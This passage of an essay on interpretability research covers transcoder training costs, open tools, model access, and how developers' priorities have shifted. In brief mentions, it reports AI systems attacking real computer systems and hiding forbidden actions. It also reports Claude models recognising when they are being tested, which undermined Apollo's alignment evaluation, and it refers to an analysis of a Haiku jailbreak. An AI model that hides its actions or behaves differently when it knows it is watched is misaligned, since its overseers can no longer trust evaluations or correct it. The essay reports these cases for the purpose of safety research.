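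The cost rises steeply because three things grow together. Each feature needs an encoder vector and, on average, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers, so

parameters ≈ features × width of the residual stream × (1 + layers / 2)

and training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. This rule reproduces both Gemma estimates to within about 3%.

For a hypothetical open model with 60 layers and a residual stream of 7,000 numbers, training a transcoder as large as Haiku's on as many tokens would take about 350,000 H100-hours, or about $1 million. That is too expensive for most academic groups but modest for a large company or a government institute. The estimate excludes failed runs, and 30 million features might not be enough, since they left a sizeable error even for Haiku.

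Storage can be as troublesome as computing. The transcoder has to learn from the input and output of every MLP layer on every training token. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers and a stream of 2,048 numbers, that is

16 × 2 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, the data for a billion tokens would fill about 130 terabytes. Draye and colleagues used 300 million tokens and reported that these needed about 20 terabytes, around half of what the same arithmetic gives. They reduced this to about 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers, which introduced an error of 12.5%, and compressing them.

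Recomputing the activations whenever training needs them avoids the need for storage, but it is slower if the transcoder is trained on the same text several times.

### Engineers as well as processors

Ameisen and colleagues also describe the engineering in detail. A cross-layer transcoder is too big for one processor, so the team divided its features among many and combined their partial predictions at every training step. Each processor did the same amount of calculation as for ordinary transcoders, but traffic between processors grew with the number of layers.

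Their paper has 27 authors and also credits the teams that trained the models, ran the computing cluster and provided security. An outside group would need to replace some of that work before it could start studying circuits.

Draye and colleagues built CLT-Forge largely because companies such as Anthropic keep their training software private. Their free library handles the whole process, from saving activations to displaying graphs. Because few features are active at once, it looks up only the decoder vectors for a token's active features instead of multiplying by all of them, which is faster once the transcoder is sparse enough. Anthropic's team had suggested this kind of optimization but hadn't implemented it.

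Draye and 10 colleagues finished the Llama transcoder in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 across GPT-2 and Llama. They say their software is, to their knowledge, the first open-source implementation for a model of this size, although Lindsey and colleagues had already reported results from cross-layer transcoders on the same Llama model in 2025. More importantly, a group without a developer's software can now train a cross-layer transcoder from scratch.

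Few people anywhere specialize in this kind of interpretability. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the number at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff. Anthropic's team is a considerable share of that.

### Skipping the transcoder

Neurons are already part of the model, so a circuit made of neurons needs no transcoder. This is the practical appeal of the neuron-based tracing that Arora and colleagues developed at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. If neurons work as well for other behaviours as they did for subject-verb agreement, researchers can avoid the largest item in the budget, which is training the transcoder.

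In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reports a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He says the results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

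These percentages depend on how the auditor treats weak activations and what counts as one function, as Cammarata acknowledges. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' meanings became more mixed across their full range of activity. A readable neuron is also only a possible part of a circuit until someone shows how it connects to other neurons and how changing it affects the output.

### How large an open model has anyone traced?

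The answer depends on what counts as tracing:

- For attribution graphs built from learned features, the largest well-documented open model is Qwen3-14B, which Hanna and Ameisen used to study planning.
- For a path between identified attention heads, it is Gemma-3-27B, in which Ma and Rui found five heads that move rhyme information to the line break.
- For patching that locates the important components, it is about 70 billion parameters. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in a Llama 3 model of that size.

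Kimi K3 is far larger than all of these, but Cammarata's results for it concern what neurons respond to, so it doesn't belong on the list.

Open models are no longer small. When Anthropic published the Haiku graphs in 2025, outsiders who wanted to reproduce them started with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They now have open models much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Outsiders are now limited more by budgets and tools than by the availability of weights. Anyone can obtain a model that diagnoses illnesses, refuses harmful requests and writes out its reasoning, but good transcoders exist only for much smaller models, and the largest open models are expensive even to run. Comparing circuits found in open and closed models therefore still mostly means comparing small models with large ones.

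### Tools from developers, models for everyone

Much of the outside work relies on models and tools that developers released. Google DeepMind released Gemma's weights and then Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma. Circuit-tracer's first Gemma graphs used those transcoders, which made training new ones unnecessary. People study Gemma-2-2B partly because the transcoders exist, and any flaw in them affects every graph built on them.

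Fellows in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which produced circuit-tracer, work with the company's staff and often publish on open models. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic described a fellow's improvement to a technique for reading which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Anthropic had introduced the technique in its study of Claude's global workspace. The improved version came with public code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

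In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They developed the method on three Claude models and used it while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. They also published the training code and versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore test whether the method works on those open models, but they can't check what it revealed about Claude.

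OpenAI has trained models specifically to have readable circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. This often left a small circuit whose parts matched natural concepts.

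This approach avoids the risk that a transcoder gets the right output by the wrong steps, because there is no substitute network. At a given size, sparser weights made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and production models have many thousands of times more. The team had early results on using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, which would be more useful for models people already rely on.

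A well-funded university could train sparse models, because the work requires no access to a commercial product. OpenAI's researchers did it first mainly because they had the idea, the staff and the computing power.

### Developers are changing their priorities

Two of the companies best placed to find circuits in large models have moved away from the goal of explaining those models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly and on which it could measure progress.

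Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

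Circuits are still useful in such investigations. They suit questions like the misreported 491, where there is a specific output, a suspicion about its cause, and a decision that depends on the answer. But the aim is now a diagnosis good enough to act on, and a faster method will often provide one. If that continues, long studies that try to explain a whole behaviour, such as the one of names in GPT-2, may increasingly come from outside the large companies.

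### Does the best work belong inside developers?

The first argument for doing this research inside a developer is that the findings are more relevant. A safety problem in a model used by millions of people matters more than a tidy circuit in GPT-2, and some problems appear only in the most capable models. Nanda and colleagues give Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Its ability to recognise tests arose naturally from its training, which made it more informative than an artificial example in a small model.

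Findings about a model are most useful before its release, when the developer can still retrain it, and outsiders seldom have more than a few days with the model at that stage. The developer can also trace a strange feature to the training data that caused it. There are sound reasons not to share everything, since full access to a model's internals makes it easier to copy the model or find ways around its safety training.

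The opposing argument is that outsiders can't fully check the evidence. Anthropic chose which Haiku cases to present, how to group the features and how strongly to alter them in the interventions. Its researchers acknowledged that the method failed to give satisfying insight on most of the prompts they tried, but readers can't examine those failures. The company also has a commercial interest in how safe its models appear. That interest can matter even when researchers act in good faith, because anyone can stop looking too early after finding a reassuring explanation.

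The original studies of the GPT-2 name circuit and of induction heads were careful work by capable researchers, but outsiders who checked them on open models still overturned part of each. There is no reason to think that studies of Claude need less correction.

Many findings on open models have never been rechecked, even though the weights are available. A closed-model study can also make predictions that anyone can test with ordinary prompts. For example, the account of Haiku's jailbreak predicted that discouraging punctuation would make the model comply for longer, and a user with no special access could have tried that.

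How much to discount a result from a closed model therefore depends on the claim. The finding that the model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas deserves considerable confidence, because a similar path turned up in Gemma. The claim that Haiku picks a rhyming word at the line break deserves less, since only part of it has support from another model. For a finding about the cause of one error in Opus 4.6, readers have little besides Anthropic's word. That finding may still be the best evidence available for a decision about Opus 4.6, but establishing a general fact about language models requires a different standard.

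Newer evidence on the rhyme comes from Opus 4.6. Anthropic applied its activation oracle at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the resulting description predicted a punchline about a rabbit. This doesn't show that the model used the information to write its line. Opus 4.6 may also have read the answer, because its training data included web pages up to May 2025, two months after Anthropic published the couplet and its ending.

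### Letting outsiders test closed models

Releasing Haiku's transcoder without the model would be of limited help. A transcoder takes the model's activations as input, and outsiders would have none to feed into it. They could study its vectors but couldn't run interventions. The vectors would also reveal a good deal about the MLP layers the transcoder imitates, which the company may want to protect.

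A developer could instead accept prompts from outside researchers and publish every resulting graph, including the useless ones. This would keep the developer from showing only favourable cases, without releasing the weights. The developer would still control the transcoder and the software.

Controlled access to the model itself, which Casper and colleagues describe as "de facto white-box" access, would let outside researchers do more. For instance, the missing test of Haiku's rhymes would need only a few saved activations and a few hundred generated lines. The developer could limit the number of requests to make the model harder to reconstruct.

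Outside testers currently have much more restricted access. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one early version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Both groups' findings concern the model's behaviour.

Apollo gave no formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the group didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without lengthy further experiments. Anthropic had the same problem, so it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and reran its audits. Outside testers could try this if they were able to change the model's activations, but they wouldn't need a copy of its weights.
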